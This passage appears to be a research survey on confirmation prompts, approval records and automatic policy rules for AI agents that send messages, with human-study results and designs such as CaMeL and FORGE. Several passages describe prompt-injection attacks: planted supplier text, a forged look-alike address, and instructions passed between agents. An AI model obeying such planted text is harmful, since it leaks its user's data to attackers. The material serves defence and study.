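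AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares this with a second feature, "return of control", in which the application receives the proposed call, lets the user edit it and then carries it out itself. In its example, an employee requesting leave notices that the start date is a Sunday and changes it. This suits email well, because people often want to fix a draft instead of rejecting it, and the application can send exactly the text the user edited. But the agent does not check the edited values. If a user changes three days of leave to a hundred, to use AWS's example, the leave system has to catch the error. Policy checks on a message should therefore run after the user's edits. With both features, an approval expires only if the developer builds a time limit into the application.

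Nylas, a company whose software connects applications to mailboxes and calendars, has a connector that splits sending into two tool calls. The agent first calls a confirmation tool and displays a preview with all recipients, the subject and the first 200 characters of the body. The user must type exactly "Yes, send this message". During this step, the server also computes a hash of the recipients, subject, body and a secret value, and gives it to the agent. The send tool requires this hash, and the server recomputes it from the message it is about to send. If the agent has changed a recipient since the confirmation call, the hashes differ and the server does not send the message.

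This is close to the procedure above but leaves several gaps. The 200-character preview can omit most of an email, although the hash covers the whole body. Nylas does not list attachments among the hashed fields or describe an expiry time. The same message always gives the same hash, so the hash alone doesn't make an approval single-use. Most importantly, the server issues the hash before the user answers, and the agent is responsible for waiting. A valid hash therefore proves that the agent asked for a preview of this message, but not that anyone typed the sentence.

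Nylas' *Security for AI agents* calls the confirmation "not optional". The agent does have to make both calls, but the design relies on it to follow instructions to get the user's answer. Nylas chose this design because elicitation, the standard way for a server to question the user, froze all three client programs it tried, with the program and the server each waiting for the other. The confirmation also covers only part of what the agent can send. Nylas lists confirmation tools for messages and drafts but none for calendar events, although an event can carry text to its guests.

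The Model Context Protocol, the standard on which the Nylas connector is built, has only weak requirements for confirmation. According to the current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), client programs "should" ask users to confirm sensitive operations and "should" show them a tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid data leaks. An earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2024), already contained both recommendations. In technical standards, "should" is weaker than "must". The specification also leaves the form of the interface to the developer, so a program that follows the standard may show raw inputs, including a draft's reference number or an unexpanded mailing list. The program does not have to tie the user's answer to a fingerprint.

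### Approval as evidence

An approval also leaves a record that the user authorised the message, which matters even if the user found nothing to correct. In Robb's case, only a review of his account's activity revealed the "Allow Always" setting. A record of the exact screen where he chose it would also have shown whether the address was visible.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not record what she approved. Their design stores the material the reviewer saw and the version of the software that displayed it. AWS advises developers to log who decided, what they decided about, when the request arrived and when the answer came. The times are useful because an approval two seconds after a 600-word email appeared is poor evidence that anyone read it. Storing complete copies of private messages creates its own risk. If the sent message remains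 in the mailbox, the log can keep just the fingerprint of the approved message, which is enough to prove that the sent message matches it.

A stronger record carries a digital signature from the user's phone, which outsiders can verify without trusting the company that ran the agent. Kodathala and colleagues judge that none of the packages they audited produces one. A signature would show that a particular fingerprint was approved on the user's device, but not that the user understood the message. It also proves little about what the user saw unless the device displayed the message accurately.

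### Errors and contracts under US law

If an agent agrees to a price, its user may be bound without having approved anything. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did, and an electronic agent can also form one with a person. Robb's sale took place in Canada, where the act doesn't apply. In most of the United States, however, his not seeing the ten-dollar offer would not by itself have prevented a contract. Ordinary contract law would decide whether there was one.

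Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 dollars instead of 10, can avoid its effect if the agent offered no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the mistake, return or destroy whatever they received as the other party reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot waive this right by agreement. The Arizona Legislature enacted the rule as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*.

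This rule protects the person dealing with the agent, not the agent's user. The official comment on the act suggests showing that person a confirmation screen, or sending a message that repeats the terms and asks them to accept again. A user whose agent negotiates with strangers therefore has reason to want two confirmations. The user approves what the agent sends, and the agent asks the other person to confirm their offer, for example, "You are offering 100 dollars for the keyboard. Is that right?" If that person confirms a mistaken offer, this special right to escape it no longer applies.

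Section 10 offers less for mistakes by the user's own agent. The official comment classes them as system errors and leaves them mainly to the general law of mistake. The one exception applies when the parties have agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors. If only one party follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, two companies whose agents trade with each other could agree that each side must confirm orders above a certain sum. A company that let its agent skip the step would then carry the risk.

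Approval can also count against the user. If an agent offers the wrong price without asking, its user can argue that the software made the error. That argument is harder to make if the user saw the price on a complete and accurate screen and pressed "approve".

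## How often people catch a bad action when asked to approve it

Even a complete and accurate confirmation screen protects users only if they read it and recognise the mistake. A large recent test of how often people do so involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its plans to "auto mode", in which a model-based check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment that compares how well people and the check catch the same dangerous commands.

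### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to code in an environment built for the study, where permission prompts appeared as they worked. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

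The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these counts.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
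| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The published numbers are consistent, since 143 minus 6 and 937 minus 800 both equal 137. Requiring both the tester and the check to allow a command would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so adding people to it gained 0.6 percentage points. Adding the check to people gained 76 points.

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it caught. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Perhaps the commands that the check missed also looked less alarming to people. The testers had to answer every prompt, however, and people who saw only a few flagged actions a day might do better.

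The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, and people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so long sessions can explain only a small part of the failures.

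The 13.6% may not hold for messages. Some testers may not have understood the shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) they were asked to approve, whereas most people can read an email. The project was artificial and put none of the testers' own files or colleagues at stake, so they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do harm. Their expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers" while its chart caption calls them "paid developers". Anthropic also sells the product that contains the check, and it published the result to justify making that check the default.

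Willison (2026), in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps, and noted that its data came only from Claude Code. People who use those apps for email will therefore rely on a safeguard whose published comparisons with human review all come from a coding agent.

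### What approval rates can tell us

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate is not enough to show inattention, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, almost as many as someone who approved everything without looking. A user with a 97% approval rate rejects thirty requests in a thousand, but the harmful one may not be among them.

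*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers pay attention by recording how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice wrong proposals that a tester has planted. Software blocks the planted actions before they take effect. Anthropic's experiment used planted commands, so its 13.6% figure is much more informative than the 97% figure.

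Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people judge some kinds of request more closely than others. A draft email, like most plans, is in ordinary language and concerns the result the user wants. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because plans may need correction more often than commands do, and a user may reject a sound plan in order to improve it.

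Many people also turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permissions for agents' tools, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

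*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports had both problems. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval ends badly. They do show that the share of bad actions people catch when prompted can overstate the protection confirmation gives, since some users, like Matt Robb, have switched prompts off.

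### Experiments with everyday agents

Two experiments from 2026 studied tasks closer to sending messages. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

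One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 96 of the 238 unrequested actions (40.3%), so they caught about 60%. They allowed 94% of the required actions, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

The rate varied greatly with the action. Of the 34 people, 7 let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, 12 let it read private messages, and 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't asked for the call, but it was hardly dangerous, and excluding it raises the overall catch rate to 68%. Of the seven actions, the public post is most like an unwanted message, and about four in five people stopped it. That is encouraging, but the result comes from 34 answers about one invented post.

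Yan also tested two designs that asked fewer questions. In the first, a model let eight required actions through and asked the user about the remaining ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones. The 44 people in this group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. In the second, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask", saw an average of about 11 prompts, and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

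Seeing fewer prompts did not make either group stricter. The comparison with the rule-setting group is imperfect. Its members saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", and Yan added people to that group later without random assignment. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may also be too few to tire anyone. But in the other design, the model had flagged every unrequested action for human review, and people still approved nearly half of them. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

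Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval screen matters. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's original instructions.

In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can catch the mistake only if they know both the user's instruction and where the file's contents came from.

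Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
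| The same facts, organised around the consequence of the action | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information helped people catch bad actions. In the invoice example, the last screen stated what the attachment was built from and who would receive it, with links to the recorded steps behind that statement. People who used this screen caught far more bad actions than people who saw a short description, but they took twice as long and rejected more harmless requests. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. It showed no advantage over the log when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps; people approved 7 of 30 such actions with each screen.

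These catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Half of the requests in this experiment were bad, as were 7 of 18 in Yan's, so participants had frequent reminders to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary use and may help explain why they did so much worse, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate that effect. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

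### Drafts that people like

A person can read a message carefully and still approve a harmful disclosure, because they may focus on how well it is written. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) studied this with 300 people in the United States. Each participant wrote a message for one of six situations and then saw an agent's version. One situation called for a personal update to colleagues on the company Slack, and the agent's version revealed the participant's financial hardship, a leak much like Shane Mac's.

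Participants said whether they preferred their own draft or the agent's, or thought both looked good. The researchers did not mention privacy until after this choice. They then listed the sensitive details in the agent's draft and asked participants how harmful revealing each one would be, so the measure of harm reflected each person's own view.

The participants' own drafts had a harmful disclosure rate of 15.7%. The rate rose to 38.4% when Zhang and colleagues used the agent's draft wherever the participant had preferred it, and to 55.0% when they also used it where the participant had answered "both". Only 28.3% of participants chose their own, less revealing draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. Most of the others explained their choice by qualities such as tone or wording, and some of these had picked the safer draft largely by luck.

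These percentages come from a choice between two drafts, so they don't measure how often people would catch a bad message when asked to confirm it. People might be more careful when they see a "Send this?" prompt, but they might also miss more, because someone who has delegated a reply has no draft of their own to compare it with.

The models were also much older than today's, and the researchers chose situations in which the agent's draft contained sensitive details. A later experiment suggests that such drafts also occur when researchers don't select for them. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants first listed what they considered sensitive. When the agent could use their information without a privacy filter, its responses contained one to five of the listed items.

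People find it even harder to notice a problem when they aren't asked to look for one. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, including one that managed email. Only 8.6% noticed that the agent was deceiving them.

Medicine provides a counterexample. Clinicians often receive draft notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of this technology, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers AI-drafted replies to patients, which are closer to an agent's email. In pilots at working clinics, clinicians nearly always had to edit these drafts before sending them.

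These clinicians had good reason to expect errors, and correcting the draft was part of their job. They also spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note in simulations that *For the record* describes, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about 16 seconds to answer a plain prompt. The review adds that missing information may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. This suggests that a user checking an agent's message will notice a wrong price more easily than a missing condition on that price.

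### Altered account numbers

Checking a recipient's address is a narrower task than judging a whole message, and bank customers have long had to do something similar. Some banks text customers a code along with the details of a payment, and customers are supposed to compare those details with the payment they intended before entering the code. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied this type of safeguard using a simulated online bank. For some payments, the researchers changed the account number in the text message, as malicious software on the customer's computer could.

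Users were less likely to catch a changed number when fewer of its digits were different. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that 79% of users noticed when half of the digits were different, but users caught only 39% of the attacks when one digit in eight was different. Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers* describes the larger change as five or more digits rather than half.

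These customers had an advantage over an agent's user because they had just entered the correct number and could compare it with the one in the bank's text message. A user who asks an agent to "send Daniel the quote" may never have typed Daniel's address and would have to recognise it from memory. An attacker can make the equivalent of the one-digit change by registering an address that differs from Daniel's by one letter. Alzomai and colleagues concluded that software should do the comparing, and proposed a phone application that photographs the payment on the computer screen and checks it against the text message. A mail program can more simply flag an address that is nearly identical to one in the user's contacts.

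Hospitals have reduced a related error, in which doctors enter an order in the wrong patient's record, without asking them an extra question. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined about 2.56 million orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer of these errors where the record displayed the patient's photograph. The study was observational, and the doctors were choosing a patient instead of checking an agent's choice. Still, a photograph beside each recipient is easy to add to a confirmation screen and would help the user tell apart two people called Daniel, if the user knows both faces.

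### How much fatigue explains

Research on habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring, predates AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite Böhme and Köpsell's 2010 field experiment as evidence that people accept a consent dialog by habit when it resembles familiar boilerplate. They also cite Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study, which found that the effectiveness of browser security warnings depends strongly on their design. These findings suggest that the design of confirmation prompts matters as well as their number. If the confirmation for a lunch invitation looks the same as the one for a message containing a bank balance, a user who has approved fifty invitations may approve the bank balance message by habit.

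Evidence from agents suggests fatigue contributes to failures but doesn't account for most of them. Anthropic's testers got worse over time, but they were already missing most dangerous commands early in the session. Yan's participants did no better with fewer prompts. Reducing the number of confirmations is therefore unlikely to get users to catch most mistakes, unless the remaining confirmations also give them the facts they need.

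Users can't be expected to report their own lapses reliably either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which drew on interviews and observations with 12 participants, found that they could describe periods of reduced oversight afterwards but might not recognise one as it happened.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, accept that approval fatigue undermines confirmations. They argue that agents still need human decisions, mainly because a user's request often leaves out facts that the right decision depends on, and a model can't supply facts it has never received. They found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products as of April 2026.

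Anthropic's experiment does not refute this argument, because its planted commands were clearly dangerous and a model could recognise them without private knowledge, as well as a person could or better. A fairer test of what people add would use mistakes that only the user could recognise, such as a message to the wrong Daniel or a promise the user never meant to make. None of these experiments from 2025 and 2026 planted such mistakes among people's own outgoing messages and counted how many the users stopped, so it remains unknown how often people catch mistakes when asked to confirm a message in ordinary use.

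An average also doesn't show how much people differ. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to its automated check is "arguably a regression". A person who sends three agent-written emails a day and reads each one may catch far more than 13.6% of the bad emails. An employer that gives the same agent to a thousand people can't count on that, because some of them will approve whatever appears on the screen.

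## Writing automatic rules for outgoing messages

An employer can apply the same automatic rules to a thousand employees' agents, no matter how carefully each employee reads the screen. But a rule can use only the information its software receives. The software can check a message against an allowlist (a list of permitted recipients) using only the address fields, but to keep a firm's costs from its customers, it needs a record of where each figure in the message came from. The table lists six kinds of rule, from least to most demanding, with examples for Nora Lind's building firm.

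| Rule | What the software needs | Example | A message it judges wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient allowlist | The recipients and a list | Send only to lindbuild.example and harris-homes.example | Releases a quote to the wrong Daniel at Harris Homes |
| Thread recipients | The email that the agent is answering | Reply only to the person who wrote | Blocks a copy to Priya, whom Daniel asked Nora to include |
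| Sending limit | A count of recent messages | Send at most 50 messages an hour | Blocks the 51st harmless reply on a busy morning |
| Content scan | The text, the attachments and patterns to look for | Block anything that looks like a bank account number | Blocks an invoice that shows the firm's own account |
| Information-flow rule | The source and permitted readers of every piece of data | Send figures from the cost sheet only to people who may open it | Blocks "Thursday works" because the agent had also read the cost sheet |
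| Required earlier step | A record of what has happened so far | Send no quote above 20,000 dollars until Nora's partner approves it | Releases a quote whose price changed after the partner approved it |

### Recipients and volume

Nylas, whose connector previews emails before sending them, publishes sample code for a wrapper, a function that the agent has to call to send anything. The wrapper reads the domain after the last @ sign in every "to", "cc" and "bcc" address, and refuses the whole message if any domain is missing from a list of approved domains. This check usually blocks messages to addresses that the model has made up.

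Nylas recommends a short list of allowed domains, since most agents in use need only one or two, such as the company's own and a customer's. But a domain includes everyone at a company. One domain covers both Daniels at Harris Homes, and listing the domain of Shane Mac's company would have let an agent email his bank balances to every manager there. The developer can list full addresses instead, but then someone has to update the list whenever a customer hires a new buyer. Neither kind of list suits an agent that writes to strangers, such as one that looks for sales prospects. For such agents, Nylas advises dropping the domain check and relying on sending limits, human approval and the detection of unusual recipients.

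For replies, the wrapper can choose the recipients. It fetches the email that the agent is answering and allows only the addresses in its "from" and "reply-to" fields, so the model writes only the body. Text planted in the email then can't add a recipient. However, the sender filled in those fields, and the rule doesn't check whether the sender should have the information. Matt Robb's buyer was the right person in the right conversation, so this rule would have released the reply containing Robb's home address.

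Nylas suggests starting limits of 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox. These would stop an agent that keeps sending the same reminder, but only after it had sent 50 copies. The sample code counts calls to the send function, not recipients, so it would count an invitation to 400 colleagues as one message. To limit the number of recipients, a developer has to expand each group and count its members.

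The wrapper also attaches a random key to each request so that Nylas can recognise a repeated request for an hour and avoid sending the message twice. This prevents a duplicate when the connection fails and lower-level software retries the same request. However, the sample creates a new key each time the agent calls the wrapper, so a second copy goes out if the agent itself tries again. Deriving the key from the message's fingerprint would block that copy too, but it would also block an identical message that the user meant to send again within the hour.

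### Scanning the text

Content scanning is the core of data loss prevention. In its simplest form, software searches the message for a pattern, such as a US social security number written as three, two and four digits separated by hyphens. Baracaldo uses this as an example of a clearly defined rule that code can enforce exactly. She suggests adding fuzzy matching, which also finds near matches but gives no guarantee. The scan must also open attachments, because the figures in quote-v3.pdf may not appear in the email itself.

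Private information often looks like ordinary text, which makes it hard to catch with a general pattern. A bank balance looks like a price. "We make 22% on this job" contains nothing that a general pattern would flag, yet Nora would not want Daniel to read it. Users could register particular facts for a scan to look for. If Robb had registered his street address, a scan could have stopped the reply to his buyer, but it would have missed "the yellow house opposite the station", and it would also have stopped him from sending the address to a plumber. The same sentence can be fine for one recipient and harmful for another, so a useful content rule usually needs a condition about the recipient, such as "block my home address unless I have written to this person before".

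Companies can also attach classification labels such as "confidential" to whole files. Google's managed servers for Workspace already check agents' requests against such labels, and according to Help Net Security, Google plans to let administrators and users block outside agents from retrieving chosen emails, files and folders. Blocking access is a blunt but strong control, since an agent that has never read a salary file can't quote it. It doesn't help when the agent needs the file for its work. Once the agent has read a confidential file and written a sentence based on it, that sentence has no label unless other software has tracked where it came from.

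### Following information from its source

Information-flow control, an old technique from computer security, keeps this record. Software labels each piece of data and copies the labels to anything a program makes from it. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the technique to agents, mainly to resist prompt injection.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends CaMeL, a design that divides the agent's work between two language models. A planning model writes a short program from the user's request and never reads emails or files. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts facts from it. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and keeps labels that record the data's sources and permitted readers.

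#### One email, step by step

Suppose Nora tells her agent, "Send the revised quote to the address in Daniel's latest email."

1. The planning model turns her request into a program. In simplified form:

```
mail  = latest_email(from = "Daniel Price")
addr  = quarantined_model("Which address does he give?", mail)
quote = read_file("quote-v3.pdf")
send_email(to = addr, subject = "Revised quote", attach = quote)
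```

2. The interpreter runs the first three lines and labels the results. The address has Daniel's email as its source. The quote comes from Nora's own files, and its permitted readers are Nora and d.price@harris-homes.example, because those are the people with whom she has shared the file.

3. Before the last line runs, a policy written in code compares the recipient with the readers of the attachment. If R is the set of recipients and d is the content, the rule is:

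   allow send(R, d) only if R ⊆ readers(d)

   In words, everyone who would receive the content must already have permission to read it. Daniel does, so the interpreter sends the email.

Suppose an attacker has forged the email, and it asks Nora to send quotes to d.price@harris-hornes.example, with "rn" in place of "m". The quarantined model may well return that address. The attacker can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the email. The false address is not among the quote's permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses to send the quote, whereas a person looking at a confirmation screen could easily have missed the difference in spelling.

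A rule can also check where the address came from. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule that blocks direct messages to any recipient taken from untrusted data. This would stop the attack, but it would also block Nora's legitimate request, because she told the agent to take the address from an email.

#### How labels combine

When software makes a new piece of data from two others, x and y, the result needs a label that respects both. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents' conversations, writes a CaMeL label as a pair of sources and readers. The sources of the new data are those of x and y together. The permitted readers are only those who may read both:

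readers(new) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Nora and Daniel may read the quote, and Nora and her accountant may read the cost sheet, then only Nora may read an email based on both. This restriction is right if the email mentions the profit margin, but too strict if the model read the cost sheet and then just wrote "Thursday works". The software can't determine which of the model's inputs influenced a sentence, so by default it assumes that they all did.

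*Sightline* (2026) calls the unneeded labels "label creep". It tests methods that estimate which inputs flowed into a tool call, so that the software can drop the other inputs' labels. Its own method removed more of the unneeded labels than most alternatives and kept the needed ones for almost all of the attacks examined. That is a good result, but the method relies on an estimate instead of a fixed rule. Another approach is to label smaller pieces, such as single messages instead of the model's whole context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the choice of size as an open problem.

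Labels can also miss a disclosure. Suppose Robb's agent checks his private calendar, then writes "Come by tonight" if he is at home and "Come by tomorrow" if he is out. Neither sentence carries a private label, but a buyer who receives the second may infer that the flat is empty tonight. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this weakness formally. It proves that, for one sample plan with CaMeL-style labels, no message carrying a private value gets out, whatever the quarantined model does. When the plan instead uses a private fact to choose between two public messages, every message passes the check and the fact leaks.

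#### What the labels cost

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with defences of this kind complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, citing the CaMeL paper and a similar system, FIDES. AgentDojo tests agents on banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted attacks, so the figure is more relevant to messages than most evidence from coding agents.

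Some of the loss comes from rules that block harmless actions, and some comes from fixing the plan in advance. If Nora says "Do whatever Daniel asks in his email", the planning model can't make a plan because it isn't allowed to read the email.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think the comparison is unfair to the defences. The protected agent fails a task as soon as a rule blocks a necessary step, while the unprotected agent may take any number of risky steps without asking anyone. A real product could ask a person whether to allow the blocked step. Their own agent, Prudentia, also gives the planning model the labels and the rules, so the model can look for a way to complete the task that complies. Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES.

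Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if all recipients are allowed to read the data or if no untrusted text has influenced the decision to send. The second condition lets users share private files when they choose to. But if the agent confuses two Slack channels without any attacker's help, it can meet that condition and post the message to the wrong channel. A developer who wants to guard against accidents as well as attacks can require the first condition every time, but users will then have to approve more messages.

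#### Later versions

Several systems from 2026 build on CaMeL or compete with it. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes its steps in a programming language whose type checker rejects any program that could break the rules, before any of it runs. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the agent can read a result and then write further steps under the same rules. The system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

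In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when one agent hands work to another, as Mac's finance agent reportedly did. They built a system of three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to read a database and one to send messages. The user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained planted instructions to send a copy to an outside email address.

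The first two agents followed their plans correctly. But the coordinating agent included the summary, which contained the planted text, in its instruction to the sending agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with the labels attached. Mac's balances would then have reached the second agent still marked as readable only by him.

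Automatic rules are harder to apply to agents that use a screen, because a click or keystroke doesn't specify a recipient and a body the way a tool call can. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to such agents but leaves out the policies that check outgoing data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one system, SPIDES, that tries to fill this gap by carrying labels from parts of a web page to checks on typing and clicking. The survey also describes GAAP, which keeps a record across tasks of what an agent has disclosed. That record could matter when messages that are harmless on their own reveal sensitive information in combination.

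### Rules on what has happened before

Some rules concern the history of a task as well as the data in it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a program that runs outside the agent and records its messages, tool calls and results as a graph. An arrow connects each event to any later event it may have influenced. When the agent tries to act, FORGE checks the action against written rules and allows or blocks it.

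In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document. Hidden text in the document tells the agent to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to email an outside address. FORGE blocks the email under a rule in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
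```

The commas mean "and", so FORGE denies action a if it sends something outside, untrusted material may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. Other rules pass "Tainted" and "HasSecret" along the arrows from the document and the confidential file to the email, however many steps are in between.

Each condition narrows what the rule catches. The rule would not apply to the post with Mac's bank balances, because it went to his company's own Slack. It would also let the agent send a confidential file to the wrong outsider by mistake, if the agent had read nothing untrusted beforehand. Nora's firm might prefer to drop the "Tainted" condition and block every outside message that may carry secrets. That would prevent the mistake, but it would also stop her from sending her accountant the cost sheet.

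FORGE can also require an earlier step. Adapted to Nora's firm, such a rule might read:

```
Deny(a) :- SendsLargeQuote(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

"HasApproval" must be true only when there is an unused approval whose fingerprint matches this exact message. Otherwise, the agent could change the price after the partner approves the quote.

On AgentDojo, FORGE resisted attacks about as well as information-flow control did and completed substantially more tasks. Palumbo and colleagues state that the formal guarantee holds only if the written rules express what the user intended and the facts in the graph are correct. For example, if nobody has marked the cost sheet as sensitive, FORGE will apply the rule correctly and still allow the sheet to be sent.

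CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks for missing steps even earlier. Before any tool runs, it examines the finished plan by exploring every path the program could take. A rule could require that no quote goes out until an approval has come in. If the plan breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model a path that breaks it and has the model write a new plan. It treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

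#### Steps that happen in conversation

Some required steps leave no clear record. An airline may require its agent to offer insurance, hear the customer's answer and get a clear "yes" to the full booking before charging anything. A rule that inspects only the agent's call to the booking tool can't check whether the agent did any of this. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two thirds of the requirements in one airline test set are of this kind.

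The PolicyGuard system first uses a language model to turn the company's policy into a checklist for each tool. When the agent tries to change something, such as a booking, a separate model reads the conversation, marks each requirement as met or not met, and passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent what is missing, for example that the customer has not yet confirmed the price.

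Kang and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks four times each and counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded every time. PolicyGuard raised the pass rate from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few tasks, the gains for individual models are uncertain, but the pooled results support an overall improvement. ToolGuard, whose code inspects only the details of each call, lowered Sonnet's pass rate to 58% because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

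Kang and colleagues also tested a simpler version without the checklist. When they removed the dialogue from the checking model's input, none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded.

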